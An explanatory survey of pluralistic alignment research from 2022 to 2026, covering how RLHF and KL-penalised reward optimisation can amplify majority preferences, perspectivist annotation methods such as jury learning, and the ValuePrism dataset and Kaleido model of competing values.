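# The development of pluralistic alignment research, 2022 to 2026

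## Why disagreement is a problem for alignment training

Alignment means making an AI system behave in line with human intentions and values. Pluralistic alignment is research on AI systems that represent, or adapt to, people who hold different values, instead of fitting one averaged preference. In *Pluralistic Alignment*, a guest lecture at Stanford University, Sorensen (2025) pointed out that most alignment work assumes, without saying so, that there is a single set of intentions, values and preferences to aim at. But people disagree about assisted dying, how blunt a friend should be, and which jokes are insults. A company that trains one chatbot for all of them either decides how to handle these disagreements or leaves the outcome to its training method.

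Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) introduced much of the field's vocabulary in a conference paper, *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. They named three forms that pluralism could take: an answer that covers all the reasonable views, a model that users can steer towards a given view, and a model that gives each answer as often as some population does. They also criticized the usual way of training chatbots for fitting the "average" human preference and so treating the differences between people as noise.

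### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers build a chatbot in two phases. In the first, pretraining, they train a neural network to predict the next word across a vast collection of text, most of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the properties of the calendar year 2009. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, answered the same prompt with two sentences about Bush and his terms of office.

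Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into a post-trained model, and its objective differs from the base model's in a way that matters for pluralism. A base model is trained to match its probabilities to what people wrote, so if writers on some question split three to one, the best prediction splits three to one as well. The stage of post-training that concerns pluralism most instead pushes the model towards whatever people rate highly.

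That stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first tried it on simulated robots and Atari games, and began applying it to language models around 2019. The recipe that became standard comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), an OpenAI paper about a model called InstructGPT. OpenAI used a screening test to choose 40 contractors as annotators, who label data or rate a model's outputs. Training then had three steps.

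1. Annotators wrote sample answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3, its base model, to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
2. The resulting model produced several answers to the same prompt, and annotators ranked them. With rankings for 33,000 prompts the team trained a second network, the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, a prediction of how highly people would rate that answer.
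3. The team then trained the first model again, on 31,000 prompts and with no human in the loop. The model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the first model so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

InstructGPT's training method worked well, which explains why others copied it. Annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own annotators and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values. They left open how such models perform on inputs where people disagree about the right behaviour.

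RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert describes a newer kind of reinforcement learning for problems in mathematics or code, where a program can check the answer. Human feedback is now largely for things no program can check, such as tone, tact, advice, or how to handle a contested subject. Annotators are also most likely to disagree about these things, and not just because of carelessness. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to text, reported significant disagreement even between annotators who understood the task in similar ways and were trying to be consistent. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that project managers and clients, rather than annotators, often select the values that the labels should prioritise.

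### What a reward model keeps of a split vote

Annotators supply comparisons, while the third step of RLHF needs scores. The usual bridge between them is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden strength, and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

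The formula's prediction depends only on the gap between the scores. If the scores are equal, it predicts an even split. A lead of 1 gives A a predicted 73% of comparisons, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%.

Suppose 100 annotators compare A and B, and 60 prefer A and 40 prefer B. Training sets the scores so that the formula reproduces the votes as closely as possible. Here, giving A a lead of ln(60/40), or about 0.41, reproduces them exactly. The scores still preserve the disagreement at this point, since anyone who knows the formula can convert 0.41 back into a 60–40 split.

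When sixty of a hundred people choose answer A and forty choose B, the reward model learns the same difference in score, 0.41, whatever the reason for the split. Sixty people may firmly prefer A and forty may just as firmly prefer B, for religious reasons, for example. All hundred may instead be nearly indifferent, each with a 60% chance of picking A. Or A may be correct, and forty people may have misread the question.

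### Sixty against forty

Researchers call the model under training the policy. For each prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer. If training only maximised the average score, the policy would end up always answering A, however small the majority for A, because each B lowers the average. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 51 to 49 vote. A perfectly accurate reward model scores the first answer slightly higher, and a policy that only maximises reward stops giving the second.

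In practice developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually the one that came out of step one. They measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they separate, and multiply it by a weight, β:

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point and gives it less room to pursue reward. A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and a policy that optimises against it too hard will produce text that scores well but reads badly. The penalty is meant to prevent this, not to protect minorities.

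The best policy under this objective has a known form. Each answer's probability is proportional to its probability in the starting model, multiplied by exp(score/β). For a policy that starts indifferent between A and B, the odds of answering A therefore come to 60/40 raised to the power 1/β. With β = 1 the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the policy answers A 60% of the time, just as the annotators would. With β = 0.1 the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, roughly 58 to 1, and the policy answers A about 98% of the time. A narrower majority takes longer to swallow the minority but goes the same way:

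| Penalty weight β | Share of A when 60 of 100 prefer it | Share of A when 51 of 100 prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 52% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 60% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 98% |
| no penalty | 100% | 100% |

Going from an even split to answering A every time raises the average reward by about 0.20, and the KL divergence from the even split is ln 2, about 0.69. At a KL weight of 1, the penalty is more than three times the gain in reward, so the policy stops well short of always answering A. At a weight of 0.1, the penalty falls to about 0.07, and the policy answers A nearly every time.

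Nobody in this example chose to remove B. The annotators voted honestly, and the reward model recorded their votes accurately. Whoever set β was thinking about fluency and overall quality, probably across many thousands of prompts. The minority answer disappears because the objective favors whichever answer scores higher, whereas a pluralist would ask how often each answer should appear. Sorensen gives an example with no moral content. A post-trained model asked for a random number will say 7 nearly every time, because 7 seems the most random to annotators.

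Developers sometimes want this sharpening. If the forty misread the question, a model that gives the right answer 98% of the time is better than one that repeats their mistake in 40% of conversations. But training has the same effect when the forty disagree out of conviction, and the algorithm cannot distinguish the two cases from one pooled score.

### How far the example carries over

In real training, unlike in the example, the starting model is rarely indifferent. If it already gives A 80% of the time, even β = 1 raises that to 86%. If it gives B 80% of the time instead, the trained policy answers A only 27% of the time, so the view that lost the vote dominates. Xiao and colleagues' main objection to standard RLHF is that the KL penalty preserves the biases of a starting model that hasn't yet been aligned. When they drew pairs of answers from two small language models, the starting model's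 probability for one answer over the other was very often close to 0 or 1, possibly because answers of different lengths have such different probabilities. They call the extreme result of this inherited bias preference collapse.

Reward models are rarely perfect, and Xiao and colleagues note that a low β exaggerates a majority only if the scores are accurate. If a badly fitted reward model gives A a lead of 0.04 where the votes warrant 0.41, then β = 0.1 restores the correct proportion. Developers can also stop training before the policy reaches its optimum, which reduces the bias without removing its source. The 98% figure therefore assumes accurate scores and training that reaches the optimum. Whether deployed models give a narrower range of opinions than people do has to be measured.

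One could also change the objective. Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a term that rewards spread-out probabilities, and proved that the best policy then reproduces the reward model's split whatever the starting model was. With their first version, one of the two models stopped producing readable English, which is the problem the KL penalty exists to prevent. A modified version, which applies the new term only to text that the starting model finds reasonably likely, kept the language natural and cut the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41% on the two models, by their own measure. This repair is partial, and because it matches the policy to the reward model, the policy can be no more representative than the annotators behind the scores, who might be, for example, a group of forty contractors.

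A chatbot can also write a third answer that sets out both A and B. If annotators like that answer best, RLHF will make the chatbot more likely to give it. Sorensen therefore expects post-training to make models better at writing answers that cover several views, to the extent that people prefer them, but worse at matching how often a population holds each view.

### Value pluralism

The word "pluralistic" has an older history in philosophy. Value pluralism is the view that there are several fundamental values, which can conflict and may have no common scale to rank them on. Monists hold that every value reduces to one. Isaiah Berlin, a philosopher and historian of ideas at Oxford, did most to make pluralism known, beginning with his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty", which he republished in 1969 in *Four Essays on Liberty*. For example, liberty and equality are both worth having, but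 a society may have to give up some of one to get more of the other. A reward model looks monist by comparison, because it places every answer on a single numerical scale. Sorensen and colleagues cite Berlin among the theorists behind their case for pluralism, but the fit is loose. The conflict Berlin described can arise within one person who cares about both values, whereas alignment training also has to deal with disagreement between people. Alignment researchers use "pluralism" for both. For disagreement between people, Sorensen turns to the political philosopher John Rawls, who described modern democracies as home to doctrines that are "incompatible yet reasonable".

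### The cases, 2022 to 2026

Researchers and developers took up the problem along several lines, which overlap in time.

| Years | Case | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Annotators who disagree | Models that predict the labels of different annotators, not one merged label |
| 2023 | Value Kaleidoscope | A dataset of competing values in everyday situations |
| 2024 | The first roadmap | Definitions of pluralistic models and benchmarks |
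| 2023–2025 | Range of opinion | Comparisons of models' answers with those of surveyed populations |
| 2024 | Modular Pluralism | A language model that works with smaller models of particular communities |
| 2025 | OvertonBench | A benchmark for the viewpoints that an answer covers |
| 2024–2025 | Individual preferences | Datasets that link people to their choices among chatbot answers |
| 2023–2026 | Frontier developers | The rules and practice of companies that train the most capable models |
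| 2024–2026 | Workshops, surveys and a second roadmap | The organisation of the field and its revised agenda |

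## Learning from annotators who disagree

Researchers merged people's judgments into single labels long before anyone trained a chatbot on ratings. In natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, a team building a filter for abusive comments would typically show each comment to several annotators. If three of them called it toxic and two did not, the team recorded the comment as toxic and did not use the two dissenting labels.

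Researchers had sensible reasons for majority voting. Some annotators on crowdsourcing sites click at random, and collecting several labels per item protects against any one of them. Reducing those labels to one also gives researchers a single answer for training and scoring a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) accept in *Jury Learning* that majority voting worked well for recognising objects in images, but it does much worse with insults. They cite a toxicity classifier with a 0.95 chance of ranking a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, a common measure of performance. The figure fell to 0.73 when the scoring properly accounted for annotators outside the majority.

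### Data perspectivism

Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, objected that merging labels overlooks systematic differences between annotators, which often come from their social background or experiences. The view that such differences carry information and that datasets should keep them is called data perspectivism. Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, credit the idea to a 2020 paper by Valerio Basile, a computer scientist at the University of Turin.

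Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish weak from strong perspectivism. Weak perspectivism gathers many opinions on each item and reduces them to one label before training, as when a panel of doctors debates a scan until they agree on a diagnosis. Strong perspectivism keeps all the labels during training, testing or both. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile published a conference version of the paper in 2023.

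Suppose six annotators call a comment toxic and four call it harmless. A weak perspectivist might store "toxic", or throw the comment out because the majority is too thin to trust. A strong perspectivist might train the model to predict "60% toxic", known as a soft label, or might keep all ten labels and record who gave each one. The border between the two forms is blurry. Another option is to copy the comment ten times, marking six copies toxic and four harmless. Basile and colleagues call this the easiest strong method in one passage but list it as weak in their summary of techniques.

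They extended the argument beyond matters of taste. In a study they cite, pathologists grading ovarian cancer slides reached an agreement of only 0.25, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But a dissenting pathologist may be wrong about the tumour, while it is much less clear what an annotator would be wrong about when disagreeing over whether something is an insult. In 2022, the NLP researcher Barbara Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for cases where several labels are plausible, because "disagreement" can imply that somebody has made a mistake.

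Basile and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the labels has drawbacks. A team has to pay more annotators, most standard training methods are designed for one label per item, and the team no longer has a single answer key for grading the result.

### One output for each annotator

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, turned the strong form into a working classifier. They used two collections of social media text that include each annotator's labels. The Gab Hate Corpus contains posts from the network Gab, which 18 annotators marked for hate speech. GoEmotions contains Reddit comments, which 82 annotators marked for emotion. Davani and colleagues treated six of the emotions as separate yes-or-no questions, which, with hate speech, made seven tasks.

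Their baseline was the usual method of merging the labels by majority vote and training one classifier on the result. They compared it with three designs that kept each annotator's labels separate. The ensemble trained a whole model for each annotator, while the multi-label model predicted everyone's labels together from a single output layer. They favoured the third design, the multi-task model, which falls between the other two. It passes each text through one shared language model, which turns the text into a list of numbers, and a small output layer for each annotator converts those numbers into a predicted label. No annotator labels every text, so training adjusts each annotator's layer only on the texts that person labelled, while the shared model learns from all the texts.

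Davani and colleagues compared this model with the baseline by taking a majority vote of its predictions for each annotator. The two models therefore differ in whether annotators' judgments are merged before or after training. The multi-task model did as well as the baseline or better across the seven tasks. This shows that a model can learn from the minority's labels without losing accuracy, even when the majority label is treated as the correct answer. The comparison did not measure how well the model predicts dissenting annotators, and much of the later literature also scored models against merged labels instead.

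The spread of the separate outputs also provides a measure of uncertainty. With eighteen predicted annotators, the spread is zero if they all call a post hateful and close to its maximum if they split ten to eight. This spread tracked the real annotators' disagreement better than traditional estimates of a classifier's uncertainty did. A moderation system could use it to decide when to leave a comment to a human.

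One output layer per annotator is practical for 18 people or 82, but Davani and colleagues noted that it becomes impractical with thousands. Plepi and colleagues instead built a numerical profile of each person from what that person had written elsewhere. They studied some 13,000 Reddit users who had judged whether the people in 21,000 stories of personal conflict were in the wrong. On situations that were absent from training, their most accurate method predicted 69.6% of verdicts correctly. That is poor, because about 71% of all the verdicts in the data were "not in the wrong", and a program that always gave this answer would do as well. When new users judged situations that were in the training data, accuracy reached 86%. A method given only an ID number for each new user came within two points of that, which suggests that the models had mostly learned about the situations and little about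 the people.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group. This takes less computing time than modeling each annotator separately and, in the paper's tests, outperformed both that approach and majority labels. The method still merges annotators, though on the basis of actual agreement, and even an annotator who agrees with nobody is placed in a group.

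### Choosing the jury

The multi-task model keeps annotators separate until the end but then counts their votes equally, so the result still reflects the most common outlook in the pool. A soft label can show a moderator that 40% of annotators would object to a comment, but not who they are, which Gordon and colleagues thought mattered more than the percentage. If a comment mocks transgender people, for example, a platform might reasonably want to hear from some of them.

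Gordon and colleagues trained their system on 107,620 social media comments. Five people from a pool of 17,280 had rated each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The annotators had also given their gender, race, age, politics and other details. When Gordon and colleagues reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, annotators disagreed with one another 35.9% of the time. The system classifies a new comment in four steps.

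1. The person running the system fills the seats of a jury, usually twelve, by stating who should sit in them: six women and six men, for example, or two Black conservatives, or particular annotators.
2. The model predicts how every annotator in the dataset would rate the comment. It works much as a film service predicts a subscriber's rating, by combining a representation of the comment with representations of the annotator and of the groups the annotator belongs to.
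3. The program draws annotators at random to fill the seats, averages their predicted ratings, and repeats this with many fresh draws.
4. The median of these averages becomes the verdict, and the program also reports how many of the juries would have decided otherwise.

Repeating the draw protects against bad predictions about individuals. If the model wrongly predicts a 4 for someone who would have given a 0, the score of a jury of twelve that includes this person is off by a third of a point. Most of the other juries do not include them, so the median hardly changes. The median would still reflect an error that affects most of the annotators.

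### Two juries and one comment

Suppose a commenter on a news site calls an elderly senator "a senile old clown" who belongs in a home, and the model predicts that each annotator aged 18 to 35 would rate the comment 0.6 and each senior would rate it 1.8. (Real predictions would differ from person to person.) Gordon and colleagues count a comment as toxic if the jury's average rating is above 1.

A jury with nine younger members and three seniors gives

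(9 × 0.6 + 3 × 1.8) / 12 = 0.9

and the comment stays up. A jury with four younger members and eight seniors gives

(4 × 0.6 + 8 × 1.8) / 12 = 1.4

and the comment counts as toxic. The comment, the dataset and the predictions are the same in both cases. Only the seating has changed.

The system can also search for the smallest change in a jury's makeup that would reverse its verdict. Here, replacing a younger juror with a senior raises the average by 0.1. One replacement brings the first jury to exactly 1.0, which is still not toxic, and a second brings it to 1.1, which is toxic.

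| Younger jurors | Seniors | Average rating | Verdict by average | Jurors who would call it toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 0.9 | Not toxic | 3 of 12 |
| 7 | 5 | 1.1 | Toxic | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.4 | Toxic | 8 of 12 |

The middle row shows that someone also has to choose how to combine the jurors' ratings. The comment is toxic by average rating, but if each juror instead cast a vote, with a rating of 1 or more counting as toxic, it would be judged not toxic by seven votes to five. The results differ because only averaging takes account of how strongly people feel. Gordon and colleagues use an average when the task calls for a rating and a majority vote when it calls for a category. This convention is reasonable, but it isn't neutral.

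### How well the juries worked

The jury model depends on predicting individual annotators' ratings correctly. Gordon and colleagues tested it on 5,000 comments that were not in its training data. Its predictions differed from an annotator's real rating by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives the same answer for everyone. The standard classifier's average error also varied more between these groups: 0.83 for Asian annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators, compared with 0.62 and 0.65 for the jury model.

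A version given an annotator's groups but not their identity had an error of 0.81. Group membership therefore accounts for less than a third of the improvement, and the rest came from identifying the individual annotator. That is awkward for a system in which users mostly choose jurors by group, although the program fills the seats with real individuals and shows how far each one differs from the rest of the group.

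The test of whole juries used comments that ten people had rated. The model came within 0.27 points of the ten-person average, and the standard classifier came within 0.41.

Gordon and colleagues tested whether the choice of jury matters in practice by asking 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to each compose a jury of twelve for an imaginary platform. They could analyse 16 of the juries. The annotators behind the original dataset were 74% white, so a standard classifier trained on it in effect uses a jury with that make-up. By comparison, the share of non-white members in the moderators' juries was 2.9 times as large, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as large. These juries changed the outcome for 14% of comments.

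A changed verdict on about one comment in seven adds up to a lot of comments on a platform that handles millions. However, the figure comes from a few moderators and an invented platform, and the comparison was with a standard classifier, so part of the change may be due to the different model rather than the different jurors. There is also no agreed answer key to show whether the new verdicts were better. Somebody always chooses whose labels count, if only by choosing where to recruit annotators, and a jury puts this otherwise hidden choice on record, where people can criticize it. The choice is also easier to abuse, since a company that wanted to remove fewer comments could seat the people who object least, and Gordon and colleagues' case for the system assumes that its users mean well.

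Both systems came out before ChatGPT and are built on BERT and its relatives, language models that are tiny by present standards. Their error rates reflect what such models could do in 2022 and do not show the limits of what a current model could predict about an annotator.

### Dissent or mistake

A model that accurately predicts each annotator's labels will also reproduce the errors of annotators who misread the instructions. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), who are sympathetic to perspectivism, raise this problem in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*. Some annotators are careless or send spam, and others answer a different question from the one the researchers intended. People asked whether a photograph shows a bird, for example, may disagree because nobody told them whether a painting of a bird counts. Venezuelan workers labelling images made apparent errors because some of the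 English category names and their Spanish translations covered slightly different sets of objects. A dataset that keeps every label includes all these disagreements, even though none of them reflects a difference in values.

Annotators also disagree because they lack context, and this kind of disagreement is harder to classify. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which annotators judged the same outfits under two descriptions of the task. People were more likely to say that an outfit had certain features than that it broke a dress code banning those features, apparently because they were thinking about the consequences for the wearer. Two annotators with the same views about clothes can therefore disagree if they imagine different uses for their labels. In a survey of crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk, more than two-thirds thought that knowing the purpose of a task would help them.

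Majority voting does not solve the problem either. A merged label, like a reward model's pooled score, does not separate mistakes from sincere opinions, and the vote discards whichever is less common. On hard medical images, most annotators may be wrong and outvote the few real experts. The losses are also not random. Fleisig and colleagues cite evidence that merged labels agree disproportionately with white annotators. The objection is therefore best treated as a reason to collect better data, which is also how Fleisig and colleagues treat it.

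Researchers can include control questions on which no attentive person could disagree, and check whether annotators give the same answer when they see an item twice. Both methods screen out careless workers without penalising anyone for holding a minority view. They don't catch honest misunderstandings, because someone who has misread the guidelines will misread them the same way the second time. Catching those requires telling annotators what the labels are for and giving them an "unsure" option and space for comments. Researchers also have to decide in advance whether they want annotators to give their own opinions or apply a fixed rule. An unusual label is probably a mistake if the guidelines define hate speech precisely, but probably not if they ask what the annotator finds hateful.

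A related objection is that the demographic attributes people usually use to explain disagreement may predict it less well than other facts about the annotator. In work that Fleisig and colleagues review, race helped to predict how people labelled hate speech, but gender and education did not. Social media habits and opinions about online toxicity helped a great deal. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi et al., 2025) again uses Reddit's verdicts on personal conflicts, this time to test what information about an annotator helps a model predict their verdicts. Accuracy was 71.4% when the model was given five of the person's own comments on similar situations, compared with 67.1% for five comments picked at random. Sorting the comments by whether they disclosed demographics, experiences, attitudes or relationships did not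 beat drawing on the unsorted pool. These gains are small on data where roughly 70% of verdicts go the same way, but they fit the results from the jury model, in which the individual mattered more than the group.

*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides annotator disagreement that isn't plain error into two kinds, ambiguity and polyphony. An input is ambiguous if it lacks information that a reader needs. For example, "I will take this bitch out" might be a threat against a woman or a plan to walk a dog. An input is polyphonic if its meaning is clear but people still judge it differently, as with "I hate boomers", where people disagree about whether a generation can be a target of hate speech. A soft label of 60% toxic could result from either kind, but a good system would handle them differently, using more context to resolve ambiguity and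 giving an account of the competing views when an input is polyphonic.

Khurana and colleagues then looked at how 64 papers evaluated models meant to capture subjective judgments. Most measured how accurately a model predicted people's labels. None directly tested whether a model could tell ambiguity from polyphony, only one directly tested whether it could recognise why an input divides people, and none examined whether users could understand the disagreement they were shown. The gap is striking even though Khurana and colleagues call their search indicative and a single author coded each paper, apart from about a tenth that they used to align their judgments. Basile and colleagues had listed separating subjectivity from error as an open problem in 2021. By 2026 researchers had defined the problem more precisely and had some methods for spotting mistaken labels, but they still mostly graded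 models on whether they matched the labels, regardless of the reasons for those labels.

### From labels to answers

Alignment researchers adopted the idea that disagreement is a signal, partly through people who worked on both problems and partly through a shared literature, including the first workshop on perspectivist NLP in 2022. The DICES dataset, which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues published in 2023, applies this idea to chatbots. It collects safety ratings of conversations from many people and keeps each rating together with the rater's background. Developers can then see which groups of raters consider a reply unsafe, not just whether most raters passed it. The idea of a jury also carried over to the jury-pluralistic benchmarks that Sorensen and colleagues proposed in 2024.

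The systems of 2022 only classify text that somebody else has written. A moderation filter has to keep or remove a comment, so one side loses whenever annotators disagree. A chatbot has far more options because it writes its own text. Fleisig and colleagues imagine one annotator who prefers an answer because it is free of discrimination and another who prefers a different answer because it is short. Their votes conflict, but a short answer without discrimination would please both. To write it, a system needs information about what each annotator cared about. Davani's output layers and Gordon's juries predict whether a person would object to a comment, but not why.

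## Value Kaleidoscope: a dataset of competing values

"Value Kaleidoscope" (2023) was the first large attempt to collect the reasons behind moral judgments. It grew out of an earlier system that gave only verdicts.

### One verdict per situation

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced that system, Delphi, a language model that judges everyday situations. Visitors to its website typed in an act, and Delphi answered in a few words. It judged that killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) give these examples in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* and report that Delphi was trained on 1.7 million judgments, mainly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. On situations it had not seen, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' label 92.8% of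 the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4.

Jiang and colleagues give lying to protect a loved one's feelings as an example of conflicting norms, since it is wrong to lie and also wrong to hurt the people one loves. They use it to argue that a machine should learn morality from examples, because fixed rules cannot settle such conflicts. But Delphi returns a single verdict that doesn't show which norm took priority, so someone who cares more about honesty than the average crowdworker cannot tell whether to discount it.

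In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) asked a model for the considerations on each side of a question. They sorted these into values (goods or ideals people pursue, such as happiness), rights (claims people have against others) and duties (obligations people owe).

### Building ValuePrism

The situations in their dataset, ValuePrism, came from 1.3 million queries that visitors had typed into Delphi. Sorensen and colleagues used a language model to filter out entries that were not actions or had nothing to do with morality, and reduced the large share of toxic and sexual material. About 31,000 situations remained. They reflect what people type when testing an AI's moral judgment. The largest cluster, with 732 entries, is about stealing bread to relieve hunger. Another 68 are about killing a bear, and 62 about lying to friends, mostly to spare their feelings.

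People wrote the situations, and GPT-4 wrote everything else. The researchers prompted it to list any value, right or duty that people might consider relevant, even if some opposed each other. For each one, GPT-4 added a short explanation and a label, called the valence, showing whether it supports the act, opposes it, or could do either. For driving 50 mph over the limit to get one's wife to a hospital, GPT-4 listed her well-being and the duty to protect one's family in favour, and safety and the duty to obey the law against.

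| Type | Total | Distinct | Average per situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 97,700 | 4,200 | 3.15 |
| Rights | 49,000 | 4,600 | 1.58 |
| Duties | 71,600 | 12,800 | 2.31 |

Generating all 218,000 items cost $1,043.80. Paying crowdworkers to write that many would have been prohibitively expensive. Sorensen and colleagues also had what they call an anecdotal impression that their own lists were more accurate than GPT-4's but less comprehensive.

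Crowdworkers then checked the items for a tenth of the situations, three workers to each item. An item counted as good if it was relevant, sensible and reasonable, and workers were supposed to approve a reasonable item even if they disagreed with it. All three approved 91% of the items and accepted the valence label for 87%.

The workers hardly agreed on which items were bad, though. Individually, they approved 97% of the items. If three people each rejected a random 3%, all three would approve about 91% (0.97 cubed), which is the figure the study found. The workers' agreement on quality was 0.04, barely above the level expected by chance. Sorensen and colleagues reasonably attribute this to a known weakness of the statistic when nearly all the answers are the same. Few items struck anyone as unreasonable, but later users can't rely on the check to identify a bad 9% to delete.

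### From a situation to a list

Sorensen and colleagues used ValuePrism to train Kaleido, an open model whose main version has 3 billion parameters. It performs four tasks, which they illustrate with the example of lying to protect a friend's feelings.

| Task | Kaleido receives the lie and | Kaleido returns |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | nothing else | "Honesty", or "Friend's well-being" |
| Judge relevance | Honesty | Yes |
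| Judge relevance | Economic well-being | No |
| Judge valence | Honesty | Opposes |
| Judge valence | Friend's well-being | Supports |
| Explain | Honesty | Someone who values honesty may prefer the truth even if it hurts |

The training used no human judgments of relevance. The "yes" examples were items GPT-4 had written for the situation, and the "no" examples were items it had written for other situations. The relevance score therefore estimates whether GPT-4 would have listed an item. When Sorensen and colleagues compared the score with the share of people who found an item relevant, the correlation was weak, between 0.25 and 0.31 depending on model size. The largest model had the lowest correlation.

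The full system combines the tasks.

1. Kaleido generates 100 candidate values, rights and duties for the situation.
2. It scores each candidate for relevance. The program sorts them from highest to lowest and drops those below a cut-off.
3. The program works down the list and drops any candidate whose wording or meaning is too close to one of the same type that it has already kept.
4. Kaleido judges the valence of each remaining item and can write an explanation for it.

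For the lie, five of the hundred candidates might fare as follows. The scores are invented.

| Candidate | Relevance | Outcome | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value: honesty | 0.95 | Kept | Opposes |
| Value: friend's well-being | 0.90 | Kept | Supports |
| Value: truthfulness | 0.85 | Dropped, too close to honesty | |
| Duty to be truthful | 0.80 | Kept | Opposes |
| Value: economic well-being | 0.05 | Dropped, irrelevant | |

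The duty to be truthful stays in the list because the program compares duties only with other duties. The repetition does little harm in a list meant for reading, but it matters when the system adds up the items to reach a decision, because each item counts for or against the act in proportion to its relevance. In the example, the items against lying total 0.95 + 0.80 = 1.75 and those for it total 0.90, so 66% of the weight is against lying. If honesty counted only once, the figure would be 51%.

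Still, anyone can see where such a decision comes from and change it, which was impossible with Delphi. A user who doesn't care about honesty in this case can set the weight of both honesty items to zero, which leaves only the friend's well-being.

### The student and its teacher

Crowdworkers compared Kaleido's list with GPT-4's for 200 situations, without seeing explanations or valences. A score of 50% would mean the two did equally well. The 3-billion-parameter system scored 55.5% for overall preference, 65.1% for coverage and 58.9% for accuracy, and an 11-billion-parameter version did slightly better on all three.

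Length accounts for some of this. GPT-4 listed 7.0 items on average and the 3-billion-parameter system 8.2. When Sorensen and colleagues adjusted the system to list about 11, its coverage score rose to 86.1%, and when they cut it to 5, it lost to GPT-4 on every measure. They acknowledge that people tend to prefer longer outputs. But the smallest model, with 60 million parameters, listed 8.5 items and won only 32% of comparisons overall, so the content mattered too. The relevance filter also helped, since without it the system listed as many items as the long version but scored 51.9% overall, compared with 58.0%. The accuracy scores are the least reliable, because pairs of annotators agreed on accuracy barely more often than expected by chance.

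Matching or beating GPT-4 with a much smaller open model was a useful engineering result, but for pluralism it matters more whether the conflicts in Kaleido's lists correspond to disagreements between people. Sorensen and colleagues expected people to disagree more about an act when some of the relevant values support it and others oppose it. They measured this conflict with entropy, which is zero when all the weight falls on one side and highest when the weight is evenly spread. The lie to a friend would score high, and killing someone without cause would score close to zero.

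They tested this on two existing datasets. MoralChoice has 687 low-ambiguity moral scenarios and 680 high-ambiguity ones. In Social Chemistry, crowdworkers had estimated what share of people would agree with a judgment about an act. In both, scenarios with higher entropy were more likely to be ambiguous or controversial, although Kaleido had not been trained to predict either.

The test was easy, however, because Sorensen and colleagues used only the extremes of Social Chemistry, judgments with estimated agreement of at least 99% or below 50%. The estimates are also crowdworkers' guesses about what other people think, not a count of votes. Kaleido can distinguish hard cases from easy ones, but this doesn't establish that a 66–34 split in its weights corresponds even roughly to a 66–34 split in the population.

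### What GPT-4 may have left out

The main objection to ValuePrism is that a language model, GPT-4, wrote the values. If GPT-4 never raised a consideration, Kaleido could not learn it from this data, and the relevance filter would tend to remove it if it came up anyway. Sorensen and colleagues also tuned the cut-offs so that Kaleido's lists resembled GPT-4's. They concede that the data may be limited to the values of certain majority groups. Any such gap carries over to later projects, because researchers used ValuePrism to train and test other pluralistic systems.

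Two checks gave very different estimates of how often people found something missing from the lists. The crowdworkers who rated the items could also tick a box and name anything missing, and they did so 0.35% of the time. In a second study, about 610 Americans, recruited for their varied backgrounds, reviewed the lists for 100 situations. When asked directly whether they had a perspective that the list did not represent, they reported one 30% of the time.

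Neither figure measures the true rate of omission. Many of the 30% wrote only "Yes" or something that fitted none of the three categories. But crowdworkers with a long form to fill in have little reason to volunteer extra work, and Sorensen and colleagues say that writing a comprehensive list is hard. The gap between 0.35% and 30% mostly shows how much the results depend on whether people are asked.

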